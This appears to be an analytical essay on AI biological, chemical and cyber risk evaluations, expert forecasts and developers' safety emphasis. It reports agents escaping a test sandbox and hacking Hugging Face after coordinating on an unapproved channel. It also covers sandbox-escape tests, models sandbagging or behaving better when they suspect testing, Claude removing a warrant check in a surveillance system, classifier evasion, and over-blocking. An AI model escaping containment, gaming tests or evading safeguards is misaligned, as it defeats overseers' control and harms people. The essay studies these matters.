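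None of those participants had to grow anything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of its kind, which gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

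Participants had to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They provided a laboratory stocked with supplies, some of them irrelevant, and assessed the results without knowing which group each person belonged to. The Frontier Model Forum, one of two funders, had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

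Three of the tasks made up the core sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed all three. In the group with models, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Even this gap narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, although the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

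The trial had only nine successes in total, so its main comparison was unlikely to detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers therefore pooled the five tasks in a further analysis that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's skill. They estimated that a model makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). At the ends of that range, models would lower the success rate by about a quarter or more than double it. The probability that models helped at all was about 86%. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

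Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance, but it is probably the best single estimate available. The trial is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 made beginners many times more capable, though it can't show that models are useless to them.

This surprised most of the specialists. Biologists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would finish the core sequence. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the specialists' estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they had seen the results and one another's forecasts. They also expected a fivefold uplift in a future trial to go with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused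 outbreak.

One possible reason models helped so little is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing or watching. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, two-fifths of those who had them never uploaded an image. However, the people who used them most did no better at growing cells than the rest.

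The models' mistakes were another cause. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (November 2026), reports what they and a colleague found in the participants' conversations and notebooks. They concentrated on a step where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before starting the practical work.

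The original paper counted 56 people in the group with models as having requested the right materials, but many had ordered several pieces, only some of them correct, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the practical part therefore rises from 21% to perhaps 41%. That is an upper estimate, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, but it suggests that poor laboratory technique was a smaller part of the problem than it first appeared.

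Rodriguez and colleagues, who work at SecureBio and RAND, also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. That makes a larger uplift more likely but doesn't measure it. No laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models seems to have appeared by mid-November, so the best evidence about beginners concerns models well over a year old.

A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), notes that four new frontier models came out while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers run in between. This would work for a model that stays on a company's own servers, where the company can tighten the safeguards if a trial turns out badly, but a company can't take back model weights it has already published.

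### A second streetlight

The laboratory trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. Participants didn't have to obtain dangerous materials, set up a laboratory, join the separate steps into one project or plan a release. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that most tests of biological risk cover designing and producing a pathogen. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand the operational side less well. Hailey Wingo, a researcher at a London arms control institute, thought that help in choosing where to release an agent could be a bigger near-term danger than help in designing one.

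Tests of biological risk seem to concentrate on laboratory science because it is easier to measure, which is a streetlight effect. A scientist can mark an answer about a failed experiment, and a machine can count living cells. Trying out a release would be unethical, and publishing a good test of how to avoid detection would be dangerous. Severity doesn't explain the pattern, because a pathogen that stays in the laboratory harms few people. Developers have tested some of the other steps in an attack through written plans, as Anthropic did with acquisition, but plans are easier to write than to carry out.

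The gap could bias the results in either direction. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of making the agent and a 20% chance of releasing it effectively. The whole attack then has a 0.2% chance of success. If a model doubles only the chance of making the agent, the total rises to 0.4%, and if it doubles all three chances, the total rises to 1.6%. A laboratory trial would find the same twofold uplift in both cases. But if the other two stages are nearly impossible for an amateur, success in the laboratory would make the danger look greater than it is.

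The tests also focus more on beginners than on more capable attackers. According to the METR post, expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when they are trying to design something new. Yet SecureBio expects the first people to misuse AI in this way to be those who could almost have managed it already, and a developer would learn little about them from a trial with beginners. Peppin and colleagues also argue that research should pay more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology. Chatbots are starting to operate such tools for their users, so a test of the chatbot alone may soon cover only part of the system.

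There is much less public testing for the other weapons in "CBRN" than for biological ones. Chemistry has some written questions, including the 408 mentioned earlier, but there seems to be no public laboratory trial comparable to the one in biology. Hardly any tests for nuclear and radiological weapons exist outside classified settings.

### An exploit works or it doesn't

Cyber testers can give a model real software with a security flaw and see whether it breaks in. Unlike biologists, they don't need a harmless substitute, because they can run the same software that companies use on a computer that nobody depends on. If the model takes control of the computer, it has clearly shown that it can exploit the flaw.

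Testers can use a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice, to study longer attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses one on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Completing that many steps takes reliability as well as skill. A model with a 95% chance of getting each step right, and no retries, would finish about 19% of its attacks. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72%. A small improvement at each step can therefore make a model that usually fails usually succeed, so testers get an earlier warning by counting completed steps than by counting finished attacks.

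Cyber results can settle a question quickly. In less than a month, OpenAI went from suspecting that Astra had Critical cyber capabilities to being sure. In biology, the doubt Anthropic expressed about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 has lasted much longer. Eighteen months later, the best laboratory evidence is still the trial with models from summer 2025.

Cyber tests also have limits. Once a model regularly completes a range, the range can't distinguish it from a stronger model, so testers have to build a harder range. A simulated network may also lack defenders who notice an intrusion and shut it down. Even with a perfect measure of hacking ability, testers wouldn't know how many people would misuse the model or how fast software companies would repair the flaws, which the same model can help them find. Predicting whether a model that can break in will cause hundreds of billions of dollars in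 damage therefore still takes judgement.

A low score on a written biology test is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous. A cyber test is more informative when the model succeeds, because success is close to proof that it has the capability, while a failure may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time.

A failure may also mean that the model was hiding what it could do. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and SecureBio lists deliberate underperformance as a problem that nobody has conclusively solved. A model could hide its ability to break into a computer, but a successful cyber test is still just as convincing because the model has actually broken in. Concealment is a bigger problem for the written biology tests, which were mainly useful for showing that a model lacked a dangerous ability.

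## Whether these are the most severe risks of the next few years

Tests of a model's abilities don't show how much harm will follow, so whether chemical and biological weapons and cyber misuse are the most severe risks of the next few years has to be judged from what experts expect, the history of attacks, and what people and models have done so far. On that evidence, these risks are among the most severe, but not clearly more severe than the concentration of power or models that act against their developers' intentions. There is far less experience to draw on for biological misuse than for cyber misuse.

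### What 272 experts expected

The most direct comparison is probably *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 finished all three. The experts considered 24 risks over the five years to September 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

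They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts, which the researchers deliberately left vague. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
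|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts gave weapons and cyberattacks an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest with dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, in which developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems. Each expert also chose the three risks that worried them most, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than chose any other risk.

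But the lead is small. The interval for weapons and cyberattacks contains the central estimates for power centralization and competitive dynamics, and AI misalignment isn't far behind at about 17%. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks, including environmental harm and inequality, fall between 11% and 12%. The true uncertainty is also wider than the intervals, which reflect only how much the average might change with a different sample of experts, not any mistake that most experts share.

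The ranking also depends on how the researchers defined the categories. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI as a tool. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues note that a model helping to synthesise a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both, so the two highest figures are partly estimates of the same danger. The weapons category is broader than the one in safety frameworks because it includes autonomous weapons built by states. It also combines biology with cyber, so readers can't tell from the figure which the experts feared more.

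Dangers to public knowledge, by contrast, are split across several categories. Of the experts, 22.1% put disinformation and influence among their top three concerns, and 21.6% included the loss of consensus reality (roughly, people no longer agreeing on basic facts). If these two had been one category, between 22% and 44% of the experts would have chosen it, depending on how many picked both, and it might well have ranked first.

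Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. The levels of severity may also be easier to picture for security-related harms than for gradual social change. Either effect would favour weapons and cyber risks over manipulation or inequality. A critic making the streetlight argument can therefore fairly say that the study may contain some of the bias it might otherwise help to detect.

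The scale also treats $100 billion in losses as equivalent to a million deaths, or $100,000 a life, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could rank as high as a pandemic. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Five years at that rate comes to about $105 billion, so an expert who added up ordinary crime could reach the top level without imagining any disaster. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that their scale understates irreversible authoritarian rule, which they think may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. If they are right, power centralization should have ranked higher.

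The experts' estimates look high in absolute terms. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be about 85%. Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks are probably correlated and that nobody estimated the combined chance. Even so, other forecasters are less alarmed.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about any AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050. Experts also gave it a 25% chance by 2031, but apparently on the assumption that it happens at all, which would make the overall chance about 16%. Even 25% is barely above what the Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone, and they were considering a million deaths instead of 50.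 Some of the difference may come from intangible harms, which only the Delphi experts counted.

Recruitment may also explain some of this. Different people rated different risks in the Delphi study, with between 34 and 163 rating each one, and people who specialise in a danger may be unusually worried about it. That could distort the ranking of the risks as well as the level of the ratings. The question about top concerns avoids this problem because everyone chose three risks from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks still came first, though nearly three-quarters of the experts did not choose them.

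The Institute's panel most often expected a major harm event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. It ranked deliberate human weaponization of AI lower, alongside transport accidents. These answers support placing cyber near the top, but they are a poor guide to biological risk, because an event that kills 50 people is very unlike a pandemic. The panel also took concentration of power seriously, with the median expert giving a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

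### Forecasts of an epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely it was that, in 2028, people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

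Taken literally, then, the experts' answers mean they believed the world was already in the more dangerous condition. A risk of 1.5% a year means an average of at least 1,500 deaths a year, compared with 300 at the lower figure. Over five years the risk is about 7%, a third of the Delphi estimate for weapons and cyberattacks, even though the death threshold for the epidemic is a tenth as high. If both groups are roughly right, most of the risk in that Delphi estimate comes from something other than an epidemic.

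The 1.5% is best read as a rough estimate, because the experts had to guess how results on a written test would translate into real danger. They also made their guesses before the large laboratory trial in which beginners with models did no better than beginners without them. Someone who knew both results might well put less weight on the test.

The forecasts also seem inconsistent. When Williams and colleagues described a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%, slightly lower than for the written test. That world ought to be far more dangerous than one in which a model is good at answering virologists' questions. The experts seem to have had a rough sense that the risk would be "several times higher", and small differences between their numbers probably mean little. Their estimate for the influenza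 scenario fell to 0.4% if AI companies adopted defences against jailbreaks and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers with a different method, a model built from historical cases and expert estimates. The model covers only lone attackers. If AI raised by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The paper equates this increase with an average of 12,000 extra deaths a year, or about $100 billion.

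Dividing the deaths by the added probability gives roughly 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, and almost all of the severity argument depends on that figure. Raising the probability of an epidemic by less than one percentage point causes an expected $100 billion of damage a year, nearly five times the cybercrime losses the FBI reported for 2025. But the result applies only if the graduates gain the skill, and the models in the laboratory trial seem to have fallen well short of providing it.

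### Why biological attacks are rare

People who have spent decades in laboratories tend to be less worried than the forecasts suggest. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity practitioners about why so few people have used biological weapons. By her count, the only bioterrorist attack since the 1980s to kill anyone was the anthrax letters of 2001. Nonfatal incidents include a Salmonella attack meant to influence a local election, a release of fruit flies against Californian crops, and two attempts with ricin letters.

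Part of the explanation is that biological weapons are hard to make, but the practitioners also think they are bad weapons. An attacker can't control when a virus spreads or whom it infects, and vaccinating one's own side beforehand would reveal the plan. For almost any practical purpose, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those attacks easier too, so Olvera doubts that it has yet given attackers much reason to switch to biology.

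Even if a model spread the skill to make biological weapons, as Amodei fears, the weapons would still be unattractive to attackers. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of people to develop and produce them, so it had the skill. But a state that wants to win a war has reasons for restraint that someone who wants to kill as many people as possible may not have.

Even the number of people with the skill is very uncertain. Olvera reports two estimates for the United States. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated that 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities have it, and perhaps up to three times as many including the private sector. Michael Montague, who works in quantum biology and at the Archimedes Network, estimated that about 1,000 people in academia have the necessary access, but that only 40 to 70 of them could turn an assembled genome into a live virus. They disagreed mainly about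 how hard that last step is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night.

A quiet record can't settle the matter either. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% a year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through n years without one is

0.99ⁿ.

If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of forty quiet years would be 67%, so a record as quiet as the real one would be more likely than not. The chance of a quiet record would fall to half after 69 years and to 5%, the usual standard for rejecting a hypothesis, after about 300. By that standard, forty quiet years rule out only risks above about 7% a year. If AI raised the risk in 2025, only the record since then is evidence about the increase.

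The record is more useful as evidence about attempts. Counting only the five incidents that Olvera mentions, attempts occurred about once every eight years. At that rate, a 1% annual chance of catastrophe would require each attempt to have an 8% chance of succeeding on an enormous scale, and none of the five came close to that scale. Some plots have no doubt stayed secret, so five is probably too low. Still, anyone who puts the annual risk at 1% or more has to believe that AI will bring many more attempts or much more capable ones.

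A bioengineer writing in War on the Rocks takes a position between the two camps. As a 19-year-old intern, the author grew live poliovirus from DNA that arrived dried on a sheet of paper. Tens of thousands of workers have the manual skills for this today, but an attacker still needs one of them, because laboratories are much less automated than outsiders assume. AI has changed the design stage more. The share of designed proteins that bind to their intended target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025, so a small team can now attempt what used to take a large one. Models can't yet invent a virus from scratch. In one Stanford project, the only designs that survived were at least 92% identical to an existing virus.

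On this account, biological risk is serious and growing, but it comes mainly from people who already have training and from specialised design tools, which cost far less to build than Claude or GPT. It could therefore be among the gravest dangers of the next few years even if the models that safety frameworks cover are not its main source.

### What people have done with Claude

Until recently, the public evidence on biological misuse came almost entirely from tests and forecasts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds five cases from the company's platform.

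In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research was planned at a military research institute and would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, to affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developers later set it up to send sensitive biology requests to more permissive models from other companies. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

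Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help mostly clerical. In a third case, someone had Claude Opus 5 draft, in about an hour, a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The last two cases involved using computers to design venoms and toxins, largely for stated medical purposes. The classifiers let most of that work through because Anthropic had not designed them to stop it.

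Anthropic doesn't claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It presents the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers evade its controls to do work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, "not of the imminence of biological threats". In 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anthropic's cases support concern about biology, but they don't match the scenario behind most biological thresholds, in which a novice gains an expert's abilities. The people in these cases were working scientists, and some apparently already had access to dangerous viruses. If their work led to a disaster, a laboratory accident or a later government decision might be as likely a cause as terrorism.

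The cyber cases leave much less room for doubt because they involved victims. A group whose methods match those of Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The group also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Separately, a criminal broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In the same intrusion, the criminal obtained login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

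These attacks involved spying, theft and extortion, and Anthropic reports no deaths from them. They show that AI-assisted hacking is already common among criminals and spies, but not that an attack costing hundreds of billions of dollars is close. The criminals did claim, though, that they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of one energy company's customers.

Diffuse harm has also occurred. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three in four profiles were Claude personas posing as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked with at least 25,000 people, who had to buy credits to continue. Some disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and the model stayed in character. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* also describes Iranian state-aligned accounts that used Claude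 to write propaganda and make it look like independent news. None of this reporting establishes how many people, if any, the propaganda persuaded.

Surveillance provides perhaps the strongest evidence for the critics. A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering on a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant check from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Banning the account did not affect the finished system, which runs on the agency's own computers. This is one form of the concentration of power that the Delphi experts rated almost as highly as weapons, and it has no main heading in the large developers' frameworks.

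In a ranking by harm already suffered, fraud, hacking and surveillance would come well ahead of biology, which has no known victims in these cases. That ranking would be a poor guide to the worst that could happen, for the same reason that forty quiet years are. Nobody can calculate rates from Anthropic's cases either, because the company chose the most notable ones and is more likely to find misuse where it has built detectors, as it has for biology. It could miss a gradual loss of trust, which would not set off a classifier on any single account.

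### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious public incident so far involved no malicious user. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models, running with reduced safeguards, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, got online, and compromised OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. A research model that OpenAI used only internally did most of the hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym. A Hugging Face employee who had studied the intrusion said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

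Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. According to The Standard's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report*, 688 agents took part. One, called PHASEONE, issued hundreds of instructions to the others, although nobody had given it that role. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was not part of their test, but nearly all of them joined in anyway.

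Defenders of the frameworks can fairly say that hacking ability made the break-in possible. A model that disregarded instructions just as much but had poor cyber skills would have stayed inside the test environment. Most frameworks already tracked cyber capability, and the incident confirmed that they were right to track it. Defenders can also say that OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for the test, so the break-in is weak evidence about the models it sells.

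Critics who worry about loss of control can reply that the frameworks were written mostly to guard against people misusing models, and no person was behind the Hugging Face intrusion. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that METR had already published a report in May with 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments. None of this supports critics whose main concern is manipulation or inequality.

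Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who say they have no special expertise in AI, draw almost the opposite lesson. They think fear of misaligned AI has distracted people from the more obvious danger of human misuse. They argue that training had rewarded the models for undetected cheating, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing power and a badly secured test environment. Like Heidy Khlaaf, they see no sign that the agents acted of their own volition.

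Their explanation of how the behaviour arose may well be right, but it doesn't make the behaviour less dangerous. A model is misaligned if it has learned something its developers did not intend, such as cheating because cheating was rewarded, and this doesn't require will or consciousness. Their stronger argument is that no released model with reasonable safeguards has clearly done anything comparable.

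The Delphi categories describe the incident better than either side's account does. No human used the models as a weapon, so the incident would fall under dangerous capabilities, a category that covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident.

The severity of the danger is still hard to judge. No published account seems to report deaths, or losses anywhere near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. METR had already argued that investigations of such incidents should establish whether the agents would have been willing to do something worse. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the outside investigation, limited it to the week of the attack, and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. By then the agents had been hacking other systems for two months.

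## Where evaluation and mitigation effort goes

Whether developers overweight a risk depends on how much effort they put into it as well as how severe it is. None of the large developers seems to publish its safety spending by risk. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the launch of its investor roadshow, a step towards selling shares to the public, on 10 November 2026, but going public may not do much to reveal this breakdown. Listed companies in the US have to report their research spending, but they don't have to divide it between, say, biology and deception, and one engineer may work on both.

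Outsiders therefore have to use proxies, and each of them can mislead. Pages in system cards are easy to count, but the number depends on house style. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, found OpenAI's card for that model stingy beside Anthropic's "giant doorstops", so comparing page counts between companies makes little sense. Companies may also write more where the evidence is inconclusive. Counting named tests gives an eight-week laboratory trial the same weight as a set of questions that runs overnight. The cost of extra computing is another possible measure, but developers publish few figures for it, and one monitoring system may guard against several dangers.

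### What OpenAI and Anthropic emphasise

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven points the company considers most important about the launch's safety. The table sorts them by the risk each point mainly concerns.

| Main subject | Points | What OpenAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 3 | Better alignment; monitoring for misalignment; reasoning that is harder to monitor |
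| Cyber | 1 | Astra has reached the Critical threshold |
| Misuse in general | 1 | Greater resistance to jailbreaks |
| Outside attacks and the model's own errors | 1 | Fewer successful hidden instructions; fewer destructive actions |
| Everyday and personal harms | 1 | Safer answers in high-risk conversations, including with users under 18 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 0 | No separate point |
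| Harmful manipulation | 0 | No separate point |

Loss of control has the most points, with three, or four counting the model's own destructive actions. The cyber point is also partly about loss of control, because OpenAI describes protections against harmful hacking "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

Seven points are a small sample, and they reflect what OpenAI thought was new or important more than how its staff spent their time. OpenAI still tracks biology as a category and includes biological requests in its jailbreak tests, so the zero for biology doesn't mean that the company neglected it. The zero for manipulation is more significant because OpenAI had added that risk to its governance framework three months earlier.

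Anthropic's emphasis is easier to see in its August *Risk Report* than in its system cards. Anthropic gives at least 66 pages of the report to misalignment, starting straight after the introduction. It uses many of these pages to argue for eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that they are very unlikely to have unknown severe misalignment of a kind that would affect their behaviour everywhere. The argument for the latter takes about twelve pages, only half of which concern alignment tests of the models. The rest draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and how Anthropic trained the current models.

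The misalignment section is long partly because it is harder to show that a model has no hidden aims than to show that it broke into a computer. The section's length therefore somewhat overstates the effort spent on misalignment.

Once a company has done the expensive biological evaluation work for one model, it can assess the next partly by comparison, so the result it reports can be very short. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. Anthropic's reasons are that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

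Developers now run very large numbers of alignment tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour in thousands of simulated scenarios, and calls it the company's most comprehensive alignment test. Anthropic has also extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tests cost little beyond computing time, and all 54,000 replays may have cost less than one laboratory trial with 153 beginners.

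One of Anthropic's tests also suggests that loss of control is more measurable than critics and defenders often assume. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which the models could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

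Staff can repeat this test with each new model, and it measures behaviour similar to what OpenAI's agents did in July. However, Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested, and did so more often than any other recent Claude model except its sister version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic concedes that this makes it harder to predict how the models will behave outside tests. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% may therefore have occurred because the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

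Ho and Berg counted ten biology tests for Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic was already doing a lot of work on biology by May 2025. There seems to be no matching count of its alignment tests from that time, so alignment may have overtaken biology since then, or the two may have been closer all along than the frameworks suggested.

Alignment testing probably gets at least as much attention as CBRN testing at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on evidence from late 2026. This weakens the critics' claim that weapons and cyber misuse get more attention than other severe risks, at least for loss of control at these two companies. The evidence doesn't weaken the claim for manipulation, and it doesn't cover Google DeepMind. Meta's framework still covered only weapons and cyber misuse when METR surveyed it.

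### Who supplies the outside tests

Developers also get help from outside testers, who usually examine what their agreement with the company covers. METR, for example, is well known for its interest in models that escape control, but its agreement with Anthropic was for an assessment of AI research and development. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was building the model.

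METR had access to the model for ten business days and set it five tasks, one of which was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was not paid. It drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR did not try to check Anthropic's compliance with any threshold or assess the model's alignment. A reader who knew only that METR had tested the model before release might assume that it had looked for misalignment.

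OpenAI's outside testing in 2024 was broader and less specialised. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company describes working with more than 100 outside red-teamers before it released GPT-4o. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages and had access to versions of the model for several months. A group like that can notice problems nobody had thought to list, but is less suited to determining whether a model could help someone grow a virus.

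Government testers have a narrower remit, which matters because they have skills and secret information that companies can't easily buy. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. A few months later, the US Commerce Department turned its own AI safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

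"Demonstrable" is close to "measurable", so the American remit gives critics some support. It also means the government offers developers expert help on weapons and cyber misuse, but nothing comparable on manipulation. This could skew priorities even in a company with no bias toward those risks, because testing for a danger costs less when a government does part of the work. But a remit doesn't determine everything an institute's staff do. Researchers at the British institute helped run the large persuasion experiments of 2026, and the institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, when sandbox escapes were a leading concern.

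### What a biology or cyber threshold sets off

When a model crosses a biological or cyber threshold, the developer adds several layers of protection, and ordinary users quickly notice the first. In Fable 5.2, the version of Anthropic's November model on general sale, classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cyber work, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Anthropic then supplies an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cyber and Opus 5 for biology, so the user often gets a worse answer instead of a refusal. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), most cybersecurity tasks given to Opus 5.5 also go to Opus 4.8.

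In his January essay, Amodei put the cost of classifiers at close to 5% of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models.

They also block legitimate work. Nobody seems to have published a count of wrongly refused scientists, but Anthropic's own figures give some idea of the scale. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 and about 60% fewer cyber requests, and Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, and people were asking for much the same things, then at least two in five of the biology blocks under Fable 5.1 had protected nobody. Total blocks fell by about 55%. If biology and cyber accounted for all of them, cyber made up about three-quarters of the blocks under Fable 5.1, because

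0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

In that case, network defenders would have been inconvenienced more than biologists. Anthropic accepts some of this deliberately. With Opus 5.5, it chose a temporarily wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks while it worked to reduce false alarms.

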